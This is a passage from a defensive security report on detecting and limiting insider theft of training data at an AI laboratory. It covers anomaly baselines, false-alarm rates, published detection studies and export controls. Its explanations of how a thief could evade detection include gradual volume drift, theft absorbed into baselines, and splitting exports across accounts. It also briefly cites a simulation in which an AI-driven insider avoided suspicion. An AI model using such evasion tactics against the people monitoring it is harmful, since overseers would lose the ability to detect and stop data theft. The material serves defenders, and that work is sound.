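This method can pick out an engineer who reads slightly more than usual, slightly later than usual, from a machine she rarely uses, even though no single feature is extreme. It doesn't need labelled examples of theft. But its results are harder to explain than "2.4 times the normal volume", and adding weak features can dilute the useful ones. In Ghantasala and colleagues' trial, an isolation forest using all their features did no better than simpler methods, so robust statistics are a sensible place to start.

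A graph model represents identities and resources as points and each access as a link between them, and it learns which links are likely. Nandan and colleagues trained theirs by matching each real access with two invented ones, one linking the account to a resource it hadn't used and the other linking the resource to an account that hadn't used it. The model learned to score real links near 1 and invented links near 0.

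The system keeps the name of a storage bucket but discards the names of the files inside it. It also merges identical events within half an hour. An engineer who reads five files could therefore look the same as one who reads 200,000 from the same bucket. A laboratory that uses a model like this needs a separate score for volume.

Facade answers a similar question with a different kind of neural network. One part represents what Google knows about the person, and another represents the people who have used the resource. For training, the developers mix real pairs to make false ones, such as Alice's file access with Bob's job and colleagues. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, an ideal model trained this way ranks accesses by a quantity called lift:

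`lift = P(resource | person's context) / P(resource)`

Lift is how often people in a given position use a resource, divided by how often everyone does. Suppose chemistry examples make up one in 1,000 reads across the laboratory but one in 20 reads by the chemistry team. The lift for a chemistry researcher is then 50. If those examples make up only one in 100,000 reads by the people who maintain the crawler, their lift is 0.01 and the access looks suspicious. Reading a rarely used file isn't suspicious in itself, since the people who use it may have good reason to.

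With only three datasets, the invented laboratory could get much of this benefit from a simple table of which teams use which data. A graph model becomes more worthwhile when there are thousands of buckets and documents. Kantchelian and colleagues also acknowledge that Facade can't detect a dishonest employee who takes files directly relevant to their own work. This is a serious gap, because the expert-written set is directly relevant to the work of many of the 40 people eligible to read it.

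### Why a score is not a probability of theft

An isolation forest score of 0.76 means that the trees separated the day's activity in relatively few splits, not that there is a 76% chance of theft. The tokenisation account's 15.7 measures how far its activity was from normal, and an engineer might have caused it by rerunning two days of work after fixing a bug.

Nandan and colleagues state that their model's output isn't a calibrated probability, even though it lies between 0 and 1. If it were a calibrated probability of theft, about 80% of the events scored at 0.8 would be thefts. Checking the calibration would require many confirmed cases of theft, and the laboratory has none. The laboratory would also need to know how common theft is, because even an unusual event can be far more likely to have an innocent cause than to be a theft.

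A score is still useful for deciding what to look at first. Microsoft recommends using Sentinel's scores this way and not triggering alerts based on a score alone.

### Combining scores and setting a threshold

Once each feature has a score, the laboratory has to combine the scores. Nandan and colleagues built a simple points system to compare with their graph model. In their example weights, an event gets 0.15 for a resource the account rarely uses, 0.2 for a rarely used cloud service, and 0.2 if it is part of a burst of more than 50 events in five minutes. An event that scores 0.5 or more becomes an alert. None of these three signals is enough by itself, but together they reach 0.55.

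Sentinel takes a similar approach with true-or-false flags. An analyst can search for events that are both a first for the user and uncommon in the organisation, which avoids an alert every time someone travels or tries a new tool.

Averaging or adding up the scores of a person's events can obscure a suspicious one. Suppose an engineer makes 99 ordinary reads that score 0.1 each and one strange read that scores 0.9. Her average is 0.108, barely above the 0.1 of a colleague who makes only ordinary reads, so a thief could hide behind harmless activity. Her total is 10.8, but if the colleague makes 200 ordinary reads, his total is 20. Facade groups similar actions, takes the highest score in each group and adds those up. If all the ordinary reads fall into one group and the strange read into another, the engineer scores 1.0 and the colleague scores 0.1.

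Another option is to wait for several kinds of evidence before raising an alert. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (Kausar, Muallem and colleagues, 2026) found in simulations that this greatly reduced false alarms but delayed confirmation. Because a thief can copy the expert-written set in five minutes, the laboratory should let a few signals raise an alert alone, including any transfer of that set to an outside destination.

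Ghantasala and colleagues base the threshold on the number of alerts a team can review. If the laboratory scores 1,000 identities once a day and analysts can review five alerts a day, the threshold is the score that only the top 0.5% exceed. In a 30-day history of 30,000 scores, that is roughly the 150th highest. The laboratory should set separate thresholds for people and service accounts, or the noisier group will take all five alerts.

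A threshold chosen this way produces about five alerts a day whether or not anyone is stealing data, so analysts can infer almost nothing about the amount of theft from the number of alerts. The actual number can also miss the target. In Ghantasala and colleagues' trial, a target of ten alerts a day produced about six to 16, depending on the settings.

### Rules for scheduled jobs

Many service accounts don't need a learned baseline. The laboratory already knows what a scheduled job should do because an engineer wrote the schedule. It can turn that knowledge into rules:

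| Account | May read | When | From | May send data to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web tokenising | Cleaned web corpus | While its scheduled job runs | Processing cluster | Tokenised web bucket |
| Late-stage training | Tokenised expert-written set and saved model | During an approved run | Training cluster | Model storage |
| Backup | All buckets | 01:00 to 05:00 | Backup server | Backup storage |

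A rule works from the first day and gives an analyst a clear explanation. Where possible, the laboratory should enforce the rule as a permission, so that the system blocks the access instead of reporting it afterwards. A blocked request should still raise an alert.

GuardDuty, AWS's threat detection service, includes fixed rules of this kind. One, added in 2026, raises an alert when someone uses a container task's temporary credentials from a different AWS account. A similar rule covers use outside AWS. Neither rule depends on how much data the task normally reads.

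A learned baseline for software can take much longer to become useful than one written by hand. Microsoft says its detection of suspicious sign-ins by service accounts takes two to 60 days to learn normal behaviour. It then looks for unfamiliar properties, such as a new network address, target resource, country or type of credential. For a simple pipeline, an engineer could list most of the expected values in an hour. An authorised change to the account's configuration can also trigger the detection.

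It is harder to set a baseline for new training runs because they change behaviour for legitimate reasons. A run may use a different mix of data, twice as many machines and a new storage bucket. The laboratory can ask researchers to declare the datasets, number of passes, machines, output location and end date when they submit the job. A colleague approves the declaration along with the code, and software turns it into a temporary rule that expires when the run ends.

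Suppose a late-stage run will make three passes over the tokenised expert-written set, which is about 40 GB. The rule allows 120 GB of reads. If the run reads 160 GB, someone should find out whether it restarted after a crash or made an extra copy. A dishonest researcher might declare 30 passes to keep copying under the limit, so the reviewer should compare the declared number of passes with earlier runs.

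New buckets can also cause many false alarms. To reduce these, Nandan and colleagues added a second model that checks only whether the account usually performs that kind of action, regardless of the resource. This makes sense for routine new storage, but it could suppress the alert when an account that reads files all day first reads a sensitive dataset. The laboratory should exempt the expert-written set from any such filter.

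Learned baselines are more useful for service accounts whose activity depends on people. The web application that experts use to submit examples is busy when they are, so nobody can write an exact schedule for it. Microsoft warns that automated pipelines are a common source of false positives in Sentinel, but recommends suppressing only specific activities that an analyst has checked. Exempting an entire service account would also suppress alerts about anyone who stole its key.

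AI agents fit neither approach especially well, because their tasks may change every hour. Facade relies on data about meetings, code reviews and managers, and describes finding good features for agents and service accounts as an open question. Microsoft offers baselines for agents, with alerts for access to unfamiliar resources, but these checks run after the activity. For now, the laboratory would probably do better to compare an agent's reads with the files its current task requires.

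### Staff who join, change jobs or leave

A new engineer has no history, so everything she does looks new. Some products avoid false alarms by waiting before they flag a new user's activity. One of Microsoft's travel checks waits 14 days or ten logins, whichever comes first, before it treats a new user's sign-ins as established. Skyhigh Security's *Frequently Asked Questions about Anomalies* says its product raises no anomalies during a new user's first 30 days. A contractor hired to label data for a month could finish the job before that product began raising anomalies.

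Ghantasala and colleagues start with the norm for the person's role and gradually shift to their own:

`blended norm = n/(n + κ) × own norm + κ/(n + κ) × role norm`

Here n is the number of events in the person's history, and κ sets how quickly their own behaviour outweighs that of their peers. Suppose κ is 20 and the new engineer has five recorded sessions, averaging 300 files each, while others in her role average 50. Her blended norm is 100 files, so her high volume still stands out. After 60 sessions, the norm rises to about 238. The laboratory can hold back alerts about new tools and machines for her first few weeks, but should apply its rules on datasets and destinations from the start.

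Changing jobs causes similar false alarms. When an engineer moves from the crawler team to the expert-data team, her first read of the expert-written set is part of her new job. Facade updates its information about roles and colleagues every day, so it can adjust without retraining. A simpler system needs a feed from the personnel records to move her to a new peer group on the right date. It should also rate her access to data that only her old job required as more suspicious than before the move.

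Monitoring software can also become more sensitive automatically when someone is about to leave. Texas A&M University's *Insider Risk Management* describes a setting in Microsoft's software that does this when the personnel department marks someone as leaving. The laboratory might lower its review threshold from 3 to 2 for everyone who resigns, which is fairer than letting managers choose whom to watch more closely.

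Linwei Ding's uploads and Xuechen Li's alleged copying both came before they resigned, so a resignation should also prompt a review of at least the previous 90 days of activity, using the lower threshold. A 90-day review would have missed Ding's main uploads, which ended about eight months before he left, so a full year would be safer for anyone who has had access to the expert-written set.

### Theft during the learning period and gradual drift

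Theft that is already under way when monitoring starts can become part of the baseline. If the thief was already taking 10 GB a day when the laboratory started monitoring the tokenisation account, the account's daily median would be 510 GB instead of 500 GB. A typical day of theft would then score zero. The expert-written set would also appear on the list of datasets the account normally reads.

Ghantasala and colleagues keep flagged events out of the baseline until someone has reviewed them, but theft that the system never flagged can still enter it. Nandan and colleagues trained their model to treat warning signs such as refused requests as unusual, even if they were common in an account's history. Facade still worked with a few copies of a simulated attack in its training data, but failed when its developers included hundreds.

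The laboratory's best protection is to check the initial baseline against something other than past behaviour. Before switching the baseline on, it can list everyone who read the expert-written set in the past six months and ask the dataset's owner to explain the heaviest readers' access. For service accounts, it can compare the access history with the approved job definitions. If a tokenisation job's definition doesn't include reading the expert-written set, that access is unjustified, however long it has been going on.

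Baselines also have to change as work changes, and a patient thief can exploit this. Suppose the tokenisation account's daily volume rises by 10 GB every day, and the software compares each day with the previous 14. If we ignore ordinary variation, the median is always 75 GB below the current day's volume and the MAD is 35 GB, so every day scores about 1.4. After 70 days the account is reading 1,200 GB a day, a volume that scored 15.7 when it arrived all at once, but the gradual increase has never come close to a threshold of 3.

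Keeping a second, fixed baseline solves much of this problem. On day 14, the rising volume first exceeds the original median of 500 GB by more than 3 times the original scaled MAD of 44.5 GB. The laboratory should replace the fixed baseline only after someone has confirmed the reason for the change in work, such as the start of a larger training run.

A running total can help detect people who copy data slowly. CloudScout's *Microsoft Purview compliance portal* reproduces Microsoft's description of a feature that adds up a user's outgoing transfers over 30 days and compares the total with those of colleagues or the whole organisation. This works best for activity that is normally close to zero, such as sending files to outside accounts. An engineer who uploads three documents a day to an outside account will reach about 90 in a month, while most of her colleagues may have uploaded none.

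Ghantasala and colleagues suggest recalculating ordinary baselines every day and retraining more complex models every week. They also check whether the overall spread of scores has shifted since the previous period. If half the engineers suddenly look unusual, the most likely cause is a new project or a change in the logs, and the security team should find out which before adjusting the threshold.

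## How well behavioural baselines detect insiders

A baseline is useful if it catches thefts without raising more false alarms than analysts can check. Limiting false alarms is usually harder than catching thefts because almost everything that 1,000 identities do on a given day is harmless. Even a detector that rarely flags harmless activity can therefore produce mostly false alarms.

### Why most alarms are false

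Suppose the laboratory scores each identity once a day, and one identity-day in 100,000 is malicious. That comes to between three and four malicious identity-days a year, or about one four-day theft like the one through the tokenisation account. Suppose also that the detector flags 90% of malicious identity-days. The share of alarms that are real is then:

`share real = (d × p) / (d × p + f × (1 − p))`

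Here d is the detection rate, p is the share of identity-days that are malicious, and f is the false positive rate, the share of harmless identity-days that the detector flags.

| False positive rate | False alarms | Real alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10 a day | 3.3 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 1 a day | 3.3 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 1 every 10 days | 3.3 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 1 every 100 days | 3.3 | 47% |

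Analysts would read about 1,100 alerts for every real one at a 1% false positive rate, but only about 12 at a 0.01% rate. Improving the detection rate makes far less difference. If a detector caught every malicious day but still flagged 1% of harmless days, the share of alerts that were real would rise only from 0.09% to 0.10%.

One in 100,000 is a guess, since the public cases don't show how common theft is. If the true rate is one in a million, fewer than 1% of alarms would be real even with a 0.01% false positive rate.

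The laboratory's budget of five alerts a day means flagging 0.5% of identity-days. Under the original assumptions, about one alert in 560 would be real, and the team would see a real one roughly every 111 days. An analyst who has closed hundreds of harmless alerts by then may close the real one too.

Requiring two signals before raising an alarm can greatly reduce false alarms. If each signal has a 1% false positive rate and a 90% detection rate, and the two are independent, both will fire on 0.01% of harmless days and 81% of malicious ones. About 7% of alarms would then be real. The actual improvement will be smaller because signals are rarely independent. For example, a new project can change an engineer's working hours, data volume and transfer destinations in the same week.

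Monitoring fewer people also helps. If the laboratory mainly wants to protect the expert-written set, it can apply the detector only to the 40 people eligible to read that set. At a 1% false positive rate, this reduces false alarms from ten a day to two every five days. If those 40 people were responsible for all the malicious days, about 2% of alarms would be real.

The number of false alerts also depends on what the false positive rate counts. Kantchelian and colleagues give the example of a company that scores 10 million events a day, where a rate of 0.1% would produce 10,000 alerts a day. The same rate applied to the laboratory's identity-days would produce one alert a day.

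### CrowdStrike's study of cloud logs

In a CrowdStrike study from June 2026, Nandan and colleagues collected 60 days of real AWS logs from five organisations. They trained their graph model on the first 95% and tested it on the rest, roughly the last three days. They compared it with the points system described earlier, which adds points for signs such as a rarely used resource or a burst of events. Both systems grouped related events into one alert, and a cloud security expert reviewed every alert.

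| Organisation | Graph model: alerts | Judged harmless | Rules: alerts | Judged harmless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 96 | 87 | 149 | 143 |
| 2 | 79 | 76 | 127 | 127 |
| 3 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 807 | 714 | 2,578 | 2,517 |
| 5 | 62 | 56 | 500 | 491 |
| Total | 1,066 | 942 | 3,358 | 3,282 |

The graph model raised about a third as many alerts as the rules. The reviewer judged 88% of the graph model's alerts harmless, compared with 98% of those from the rules. About three-quarters of each system's alerts came from Organisation 4, so the overall percentages mostly reflect that company.

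The remaining alerts weren't confirmed attacks. The reviewer rated 114 of the graph model's other 124 alerts as low risk, a category that included people reading configuration settings. Ten alerts, fewer than 1% of the total, were of medium risk or higher, compared with one from the rules.

Organisation 3 was an exception because the graph model raised more alerts there than the rules did, 22 against four. All four of the rules' alerts were harmless, but 13 of the graph model's were not, including the study's only two high-risk and two critical alerts. In these cases, people appeared to be using third-party software to connect storage buckets to their computers as network drives, and some of the commands could destroy data. Someone could copy a training set the same way, though Nandan and colleagues don't report any data theft.

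The graph model produced about one alert an hour in most of the organisations and 11 an hour in the largest. Even one an hour is 24 a day, almost five times what the invented laboratory's analysts can review. As in the laboratory example, most alerts were harmless despite a low false positive rate. The 942 harmless alerts came from about 1.2 million events, a rate of under 0.1% if each alert counts as one event.

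The study can't show how many threats either system missed, because the expert reviewed only what at least one of them had flagged. A system with fewer alerts may therefore have overlooked more threats. Nandan and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend regularly checking a random sample of unflagged events. They also relied on a single reviewer, whose judgement may matter most when choosing between "harmless" and "low risk".

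The researchers work for CrowdStrike, which sells cloud security software, and they built both systems. They chose the graph model's cut-offs after a few experiments on data from some of the organisations. A stricter cut-off for the rules would also have produced fewer alerts, so part of the difference in alert volume may come from the choice of cut-offs.

Most of the notable findings involved accounts that seemed to belong to people. For example, most medium-risk alerts were about someone changing or deleting logging policies through a web browser. The logs also covered software accounts, but the study offers little evidence that the model can recognise a stolen pipeline key.

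### Google's test with 15 volunteers

Google's Facade system scores how well each access fits a person's job and colleagues. Google tested it with simulated attacks in which fifteen employees, most of them software engineers, spent two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal area of work. They used their existing credentials and chose their own methods. Kantchelian and colleagues then checked whether Facade could pick them out from more than 100,000 other staff.

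The volunteers targeted a media platform, a hardware product, security research and AI research. The AI research target included unpublished papers, source code and model weights. Investigators later identified 980 attack events, 325 of them aimed at AI research.

With a budget of ten investigations a day, Facade found three or four of the 15 attackers. The researchers assumed that an analyst who investigated an attacker would recognise the attack. They based their false positive rate for finding attackers on the fact that ten people a day is less than 0.01% of Google's staff.

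That is an impressive result for about 140 investigations over two weeks, since investigating 140 people chosen at random would probably have found none of the attackers. But Facade missed at least 11 of the 15, and about 97% of the people investigated would have been innocent. Google also probably has fewer than 15 attackers at once in normal circumstances, so the share of investigations that find one could be lower in ordinary use.

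The paper's most striking figure, a false positive rate of 0.0003% for single events, is the rate at which Facade found the first of the 980 attack events. With about 10 billion events a year, that means reviewing roughly 80 a day. Analysts would have to review one event in 100,000, or about 270 a day, to find four attack events, all aimed at the hardware product. If they reviewed one in 10,000, or about 2,700 a day, they would find almost 10% of those aimed at hardware, but still none for one of the four targets.

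Missing most events is less of a problem because one suspicious file can lead an investigator to the rest. Many of the missed events were also harmless on their own, such as looking up a colleague in the company directory. But Google considers reviewing single events too resource-intensive to rely on alone, so it also ranks people.

Facade's method of combining a person's scores found as many attackers as adding them up, averaging them or taking only the highest, with orders of magnitude fewer investigations. Skipping anyone investigated in the previous week also helped, because the same people tend to stay near the top of the list.

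Another improvement came from ignoring a strange-looking event when several people with similar colleagues did something similar at about the same time. This cut false positives for internal websites and services by a factor of more than 20 at the strictest settings, but made no noticeable difference for documents. It may not work as well in a small laboratory, which may have too few people in similar jobs.

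Google's false positive rate doesn't transfer directly to a smaller organisation. If the laboratory investigated only 0.01% of its 400 staff each day, it would open one case every 25 days. It could investigate a much larger share. By choosing five people at random each day without repeats, it would check 17.5% of its staff in two weeks, which isn't far below the 20% to 27% of attackers that Facade found. A small laboratory should therefore confirm that a baseline outperforms random checks before paying much for it.

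The test also suited Facade's strengths, since Google asked the volunteers to look outside their normal work. Google relies on other defences against dishonest employees who take files their job requires. Google was already using Facade when Linwei Ding started uploading documents, though the paper doesn't discuss his case. Many of those documents were probably files his job required.

Google told the volunteers not to take any data out of the company, so the test covered suspicious access but not theft. Kantchelian and colleagues say Facade uncovered several serious, previously unknown malicious events in its first weeks of real use, but they don't say how many insiders it has caught or missed since 2018.

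### Precision, recall and F1 on the CERT dataset

Few companies let outsiders study their logs, so most researchers use public datasets. The best known is the CERT dataset from Carnegie Mellon University, which contains simulated logins, emails, web visits and file activity, with simulated insiders among the staff. Researchers usually report three measures:

- Precision is the share of alarms that are real.
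- Recall is the share of real threats that the detector catches.
- F1 combines the two and ranges from 0 to 1: `F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)`.

*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (Kausar, Muallem and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that requires at least two kinds of evidence before confirming an alarm. The test used part of the CERT dataset covering 252 users over 501 days. The table compares the system with two simpler methods. The first three measures are numbers of people, and the last is the number of harmless user-days that each method flagged.

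| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | False alarms a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules and fixed thresholds | 0.326 | 1.000 | 0.491 | 79.7 |
| Isolation forest | 0.460 | 0.900 | 0.609 | 15.1 |
| At least two kinds of evidence | 0.576 | 0.814 | 0.675 | 6.3 |

The system that waits for more evidence has the highest F1, but it misses 19% of the insiders, compared with 10% for the isolation forest and none for the rules. F1 weights precision and recall equally, but a laboratory might prefer the isolation forest for the expert-written set, where one missed theft could do more harm than months of extra alerts.

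The system's F1 falls from 0.675 when scored by person to 0.088 when scored by day. A detector can identify an insider by flagging one bad day out of many, but that counts as only one correct detection when each day is scored separately.

Even 6.3 false alarms a day means a false positive rate of about 4%, because the dataset has only about 150 harmless user-days for each calendar day. At that rate, the laboratory's 1,000 identities would produce about 42 false alarms a day. Malicious days also make up 1.26% of the data, far more than the one in 100,000 assumed for the laboratory.

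The CERT dataset is synthetic, although Kausar and colleagues describe it as "a real enterprise insider-threat dataset". Their results therefore don't show how the system would perform in a real company. A version of the same system had an F1 of 0.898 in their own simulation, so even moving from one artificial company to another lowered the score considerably.

The researchers trained one component, an email classifier, on messages from Enron, the collapsed energy company. When they tested it on 2,000 synthetic emails about running buildings and equipment, using the threshold that had worked best on the Enron messages, it flagged none of the 300 suspicious ones. Retraining it on the new kind of email solved most of the problem, but the laboratory would need its own labelled examples to do that.

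### How realistic the test data is

In *Chimera*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked five security experts to rate 100 log entries from each of several datasets on a scale from 1 (not realistic) to 5 (very realistic). CERT averaged 1.78. TWOS, which recorded six teams of students in a five-day competition, averaged 4.25. The researchers' own dataset, ChimeraLog, which they created by having language models play the staff of 20-person organisations for a simulated month, averaged 4.20.

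The experts mainly complained that CERT's logs are full of random, meaningless text. This is a serious defect for testing software that analyses the content of emails, but it matters less for a baseline built on volumes, hours and destinations. Yu and colleagues also found that the working hours of CERT's simulated staff look fairly normal.

Kantchelian and colleagues object that CERT's creators generated harmless behaviour by random sampling, which makes it more predictable than real employees' behaviour. Real staff cover for sick colleagues, work late before deadlines and open old folders out of curiosity. This objection matters more for baselines because, if the simulated staff rarely do anything unexpected, a malicious day will stand out more, and false positive rates measured on CERT will probably be too low.

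In the Chimera paper, Yu and colleagues tested four detectors, whose F1 scores ranged from 0.91 to 0.96 on CERT but only from 0.69 to 0.82 on ChimeraLog. When they trained the detectors on CERT and tested them on ChimeraLog, three of the four flagged every item.

Those three still had an F1 of 0.46, because 30% of the test items were attacks. A detector that flags everything has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share of attacks in the data. If only one item in 100,000 were an attack, flagging everything would give an F1 of about 0.00002. F1 scores therefore aren't directly comparable between datasets with different shares of attacks.

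ChimeraLog is also synthetic, and its creators have an interest in showing that the older dataset is inadequate. The four detectors were trained on labelled attacks, whereas the laboratory has no confirmed thefts to use for training. The comparison is better evidence that scores depend heavily on the dataset than of how any detector would perform at a particular company.

### Equal F1 scores with very different workloads

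F1 can also hide most of the work a detector creates. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) tested ten language models on logs from a simulated company with three insiders. Each model first chose which employees to investigate, then examined their records more closely and gave a verdict. The main scores covered two of the insiders, one disgruntled and one malicious.

Two of the models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B, had an F1 of 0.80 for their verdicts. Each identified both insiders and wrongly accused one other person, for a precision of 0.667 and a recall of 1. But on records from before the insiders had done anything wrong, DeepSeek flagged one of 48 innocent employees (2%), while Llama flagged 39 (81%). At a company with human investigators, Llama's first stage would have been close to useless because of the effort needed to clear those people, which the verdict score doesn't include.

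The wrongly accused employee was a victim of the malicious insider, who had tricked him over the phone and then logged in to his account. Eight of the ten models connected the call to the login but still treated the victim as a suspect. The other two, Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6, cleared him. Opus, for example, found that the device and login method didn't match his usual ones and that his normal work had continued the same day. A good baseline can therefore also help clear employees who are wrongly suspected.

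The third insider was a careless employee who published a secret key alongside some code. Flynt required two warning signs before a model could refer someone for investigation, so a person who made a single serious mistake would not be referred. A separate scan for exposed passwords and keys had to cover such cases. This is another reason to let the most serious events trigger an alert on their own.

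The test used only one artificial company, and its language models read the logs directly instead of calculating a statistical baseline. Newer models may do better. The point about workload doesn't depend on these details, since any two-stage system can pass many innocent people to its second stage.

A detector can find every threat and still raise mostly false alarms. In *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (Gelman, Hastings and Kenley, 2025), two language models analysed 385 synthetic log entries, four of which contained threats. Both models found all four in each of three runs, but only about 9% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's alarms and about 2% of GPT-4o's were real.

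Their AUC scores were still 0.994 and 0.960. AUC measures how well a detector ranks threats above harmless items, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Gelman and colleagues also calculated AUC with a formula that uses the correct answer for each entry, which may have inflated the results. These models are out of date, but a buyer should still ask any vendor that advertises a high AUC how many alerts its product raises each day and how many of them are real threats.

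### Theft of training data by a service account

None of the studies cited here measured how well a baseline detects a service account stealing training data. Facade covers only people. The CrowdStrike logs included software accounts, but the graph model did not use the number of files read. CERT, ChimeraLog and OrgForge-IT simulate employees.

The case for monitoring service accounts with fixed rules and volume checks therefore rests mainly on reasoning, not on test results.

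It is also unclear how well baselines work against thieves who try to look ordinary. In *HBEE*, Ferrel (2026) found that an AI-driven insider in a simulated company, when instructed to stay inconspicuous, drew less suspicion from its colleagues than a randomly chosen innocent employee. This result may not carry over to real organisations.

The laboratory can at least measure its own false positive rate. If it monitors 600 service accounts for 50 days (30,000 account-days), investigates every alert and finds none to be false, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.01% per account-day. This bound comes from the rule of three, a statistical shortcut that puts the 95% upper limit on an event's rate at about 3 divided by n after n trials without the event.

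The calculation assumes that the account-days are independent, which they aren't. Fifty nights of the same job provide much less information than 50 unrelated jobs would. The test period should therefore include the start of a new training run, a change of staff and some routine maintenance, which are likely to cause the most false alarms. The detection rate is harder to measure because the laboratory has no known thefts to count and would have to stage some.

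## Limiting bulk exports and requiring a second approver

A thief may finish copying the expert-written set before an analyst opens an alert about it. Export limits and two-person approval act earlier, before or during the copying.

### Where the boundary lies

The laboratory first has to define what counts as an export. It can list the approved locations for each dataset and treat any copy sent elsewhere as an export. For the expert-written set, the list might contain the buckets with its raw, cleaned, tokenised and backup copies, the training cluster, the experts' web application and the viewer that shows researchers a sample. Copying the set to an engineer's laptop or the marketing team's bucket would then be an export. This works better than using the office network as the boundary, because the datasets are in cloud storage and many machines on that network should not hold them.

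An engineer with a four-hour grant can still open the files she needs. She works on them in a remote workspace, which runs on a machine inside the boundary and sends her laptop only a picture of the screen. Saving a file to the laptop is an export.

Data can cross the boundary by at least six routes:

| Route | Example | Why the laboratory might miss it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Download | An engineer saves files to her laptop | At home, her traffic may not pass through the laboratory's network |
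| Copy to another cloud account | She copies a bucket into an account she owns | The cloud provider moves the data inside its own network |
| Shared link | She sends a collaborator a signed link | The collaborator downloads directly from the storage service |
| Database dump | An administrator exports the web application's whole database as one file | Administrators do the same thing for maintenance |
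| Backup | An administrator restores a backup into a different account | It resembles an ordinary test of the backups |
| Supplier transfer | A nightly job sends examples to a labelling company | The transfer is legitimate but may contain more than the supplier needs |

A limit on the laboratory's internet connection does not restrict copying between cloud accounts, because the engineer sends the storage service only a command of a few hundred bytes and the 40 gigabytes travel between the provider's machines. Shared links also bypass the connection. The laboratory therefore needs rules in the storage service as well as on its network.

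When a laboratory sends data to a supplier, the data leaves with permission, and its safety then depends on the supplier's staff. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of a report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, roughly 50,000 people worked on human feedback for the company through outside vendors between May 2025 and April 2026, and only the vendors had vetted them. A laboratory can't check every annotator at a supplier, but it can send only the examples needed for the current week's work and require the supplier to delete them afterwards.

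### Allowlists, egress limits and a single export service

A destination allowlist lets a dataset be sent only to approved locations. It would stop malware from sending files to a server unknown to the laboratory, as the malicious LiteLLM code did with the keys it collected.

A list of permitted export destinations has to name particular accounts, because an entry for a whole cloud service allows uploads to any customer's account on that service. Google's staff presumably need to reach Google Cloud, so a list of permitted services would have allowed Linwei Ding's uploads to his personal account there. Naming the permitted accounts instead could have blocked them.

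Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes two location rules for model weights. One blocks writing the weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter. The other rejects operations on sensitive resources from unapproved network locations, even with valid credentials, so an attacker can't use a stolen token from their own machines.

At the laboratory, a rule like the latter would make a leaked storage link useless to a stranger. It would also block the collaborator the engineer created the link for, so the laboratory would have to offer another way to send files.

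An egress limit caps how much data can leave in a given time. Unlike an allowlist, it hinders a thief who uses an approved destination. Cloud storage services generally make it easier to measure outgoing data than to cap it for each account, so the laboratory may have to send downloads through its own proxy.

Both controls are simpler to run if the laboratory gives one program, an export service, sole permission to send training data across the boundary. The service sends the files an engineer selects and records their destination, which a storage log usually lacks. It can also keep a running total of the data exported from each dataset and hold a transfer until somebody approves it.

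An export service with permanent permission to read all three datasets would be the most dangerous service account in the laboratory. For each transfer, the service should instead receive a short-lived token that grants access only to the files in that transfer. The laboratory also has to block other ways of exporting data, or people in a hurry will keep using them.

### How long each dataset takes to leave

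Suppose the laboratory limits each identity to 1 megabyte a second. The time a dataset takes to leave is:

`time = size / (rate × number of identities)`

| Dataset | One identity | Ten identities with separate limits | Share that one identity can take in four hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web corpus, 60 TB | 694 days | 69 days | 0.02% |
| Licensed data, 4 TB | 46 days | 4.6 days | 0.4% |
| Expert-written set, 40 GB | 11 hours | 1.1 hours | 36% |

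The last column shows the loss if an alert fires as soon as the copying starts and someone stops it four hours later. By then the thief has 14.4 gigabytes, which is a trivial part of the web corpus but more than a third of the expert-written set. Without an alert, a thief who starts at 7 p.m. has the whole expert-written set by about 6 a.m.

Real thefts could be faster. Ordinary compression software can often shrink English text to about a third of its size, which would cut the 11 hours to less than four. A thief who knows the data could also take only the best 1% of the expert-written examples, which come to 400 megabytes and would transfer in less than seven minutes even without compression.

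Lowering the limit doesn't solve this. The laboratory would have to set it at 10 kilobytes a second for the expert-written set to take 46 days to export, as the licensed data does now. At that rate, an engineer would wait more than eight minutes to send a 5-megabyte presentation.

Even the original limit delays legitimate work. A partner entitled to 500 gigabytes of cleaned web text would wait almost six days for it. The team responsible will ask for an exception, and a thief who takes over an account with an exception can copy data at the higher speed. Each exception should therefore cover only one transfer and expire when that transfer finishes.

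Rate limits protect the web corpus well and the licensed data reasonably well. Because the expert-written set is sensitive, a second person must approve every export from it, regardless of size.

### Anthropic's egress limits for model weights

The best-known use of egress limits at an AI company protects model weights, which are much larger than the expert-written set. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes limits on the flow of data out of the environments that hold the company's weights. Because the weights are so large, a limited connection makes theft slow, and the security team has a chance to notice the unusual traffic and block it. At the laboratory's limit of 1 megabyte a second, copying out a 2-terabyte model would take 23 days.

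Anthropic called the limits preliminary and more experimental than its other measures, most of which follow established practice. In its announcement, Anthropic said it expected rates to become low enough over time that stealing weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had compromised a large part of its systems. Rates were evidently not yet that low in May 2025.

Regardless of transfer speed, export limits also protect model weights better than training data, because a partial copy of the weights is of little use. Defenders can stop the transfer at almost any point and still keep the thief from getting a working model. But a thief who gets a third of the expert-written set can train on those examples.

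Anthropic reports that building the limits forced it to find out how data was leaving its internal systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to threats. The laboratory should get the same benefit for training data, and it may discover regular transfers that nobody remembers setting up. For the first month, it could record violations without blocking them, and deal with those transfers before it enforces the limits.

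### Adding up exports over time and across accounts

A patient person can copy a whole dataset by repeatedly exporting less than the amount that requires approval. Suppose the laboratory let each account export up to 1 gigabyte of the expert-written set a day without approval. An engineer who took 0.9 gigabytes a day would have the whole set in 45 days, or in five days if she controlled ten accounts.

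The laboratory should therefore count exports by dataset, across all accounts and destinations. If ten accounts each send 0.9 gigabytes, the counter shows 9 gigabytes. Copies have to count towards the original dataset, or a thief could stay under the limit by taking some of the raw files and some of the tokenised ones. A second counter can total each person's exports, including transfers they started through jobs or service accounts.

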